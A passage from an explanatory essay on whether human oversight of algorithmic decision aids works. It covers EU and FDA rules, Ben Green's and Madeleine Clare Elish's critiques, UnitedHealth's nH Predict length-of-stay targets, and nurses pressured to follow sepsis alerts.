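The last row matters most to coastguards and ambulance services because they tend to keep software for a long time. A system in service before its deadline is generally exempt from the rules until its design is changed significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. A public dispatch centre that installs a cardiac-arrest detector in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applied.

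### American rules for urgent medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the opposite assumption about what a hurried person can check. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely mainly on the recommendation itself.

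In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation. It remained stricter about software for time-critical decisions, because a clinician with minutes to act may not have time to review the recommendation. Software that analyses a patient's data and raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore counts as a medical device, and its maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it.

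This puts the burden of proof on the software where human review is least reliable. Nurses and doctors may still respond poorly to a proven alarm, as the Copenhagen trial illustrates.

### Green's case against the human check

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that most rules of the European kind are based on a mistaken belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require such oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence shows people defer to bad advice, reject good advice and often make decisions less accurate by intervening.

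Green's second objection is that the policies do harm even when nobody intervenes. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, so the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt software that should never be used. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

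In the bail study, about 90% of the judges did worse than the software they were free to overrule, which is close to a perfect illustration of failed human oversight. The child-protection studies are serious counterevidence, because workers in Allegheny County and Colorado seem to have used their discretion well, helped by information that the software lacked or had processed incorrectly. These mixed results don't justify the broad conclusion that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green's proposal still holds, because Allegheny and Colorado could have offered evidence that their oversight worked, while the court system could not.

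Defenders of human oversight can also reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. A family can ask a coordinator why the search stopped, and the coordinator can reconsider. This is a good reason to make a person responsible for the decision, but it doesn't justify telling the family that having that person makes the search more likely to succeed.

### Elish and the moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human takes the blame and protects the system and the company behind it.

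One of Elish's cases is Air France 447, whose autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots then stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about their errors, but Elish stresses that years of automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand before they had to take control in an emergency.

The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, also fits the pattern. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case also shows the limits of the idea, because federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. Someone with little control over a system is still responsible for the part of the job they do control. The investigators also criticised Uber for failing to guard against complacency among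 its drivers.

The Cranston Inquiry did not choose between individuals and the system either. Elish's argument is most useful before an accident. A coastguard that names a coordinator as the safeguard against bad maps can use it to ask whether that coordinator has the time, information and authority to reject one.

### Targets, sign-off and discipline

An employer can leave staff formally free to override an aid while making it risky for them to do so. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that predicted how many days of care patients would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used it for older Americans on private Medicare plans. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, having earlier allowed 3%.

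A target like that leaves a case manager almost no room to act on information the model lacks. Suppose the manager has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. If the 1% applies to the total, the manager has ten extra days to give, enough for two patients who each need five more. To help a third, the manager must shorten someone else's stay. If the 1% applies to each patient separately, each stay can differ from the prediction by less than five hours.

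In a lawsuit filed that November, patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and disciplined or dismissed employees who didn't follow it. They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, based on how often appeals overturned denials of care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide for planning care. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed.

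Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it would be weak evidence about the tool, because about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials is probably lower than 90%, but it could still be very high.

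Medicare's administrators told insurers in February 2024 that they may use software to help predict a length of stay but may not end a patient's care on the prediction alone. Green's objection applies to this rule, because an insurer could formally comply by having an employee approve each decision while a 1% target determined nearly all of them.

Hospital nurses describe similar pressure over sepsis alerts. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Lisa Bannon, Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California whose patient triggered an alert. Beebe thought the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can produce some of the same signs as an infection. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood.

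*As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Associated Press, 2025) reports Nevada nurse Adam Hart's account of refusing to follow a sepsis alert. The alert called for a large dose of intravenous fluid, but Hart saw that the patient was on dialysis, so the fluid could be dangerous. He says a supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway, but a doctor stepped in and ordered a slower infusion.

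The risk of discipline gives an employee a threshold for overriding an alert that may have nothing to do with the patient. If wrongly overriding an alert would harm a nurse's career by D, and wrongly following it would harm it by d, overriding is safer for the nurse only when the probability that the alert is wrong exceeds D / (D + d). If a mistaken override is nine times as bad for the nurse's career as an unnecessary blood test, the nurse needs to be 90% sure that the alert is wrong, even though 50% might be enough for the patient. Even a correct override may not protect the employee. Petrov said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep up his log during the false alarm.

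Employers have a reason for some of this friction. Sepsis can kill within hours, nurses are sometimes wrong, and an unnecessary blood test does far less harm than a missed infection. A hospital might sensibly make a sepsis alert easier to follow than to dismiss. The same policy makes much less sense when the alert triggers a treatment that could injure the patient, as in Hart's case.

A required signature does not always deter staff from overriding a tool. Allegheny County's workers skipped about a third of the "mandatory" investigations, though they needed a supervisor's approval each time. The deterrent effect depends largely on how readily supervisors agree and what happens to the employee when an override turns out badly. Article 26 will require a European hospital using a high-risk triage aid to give its overseers real authority. The hospital would struggle to show that it had done so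 if nurses could lose their jobs for a reasonable override that proved wrong.
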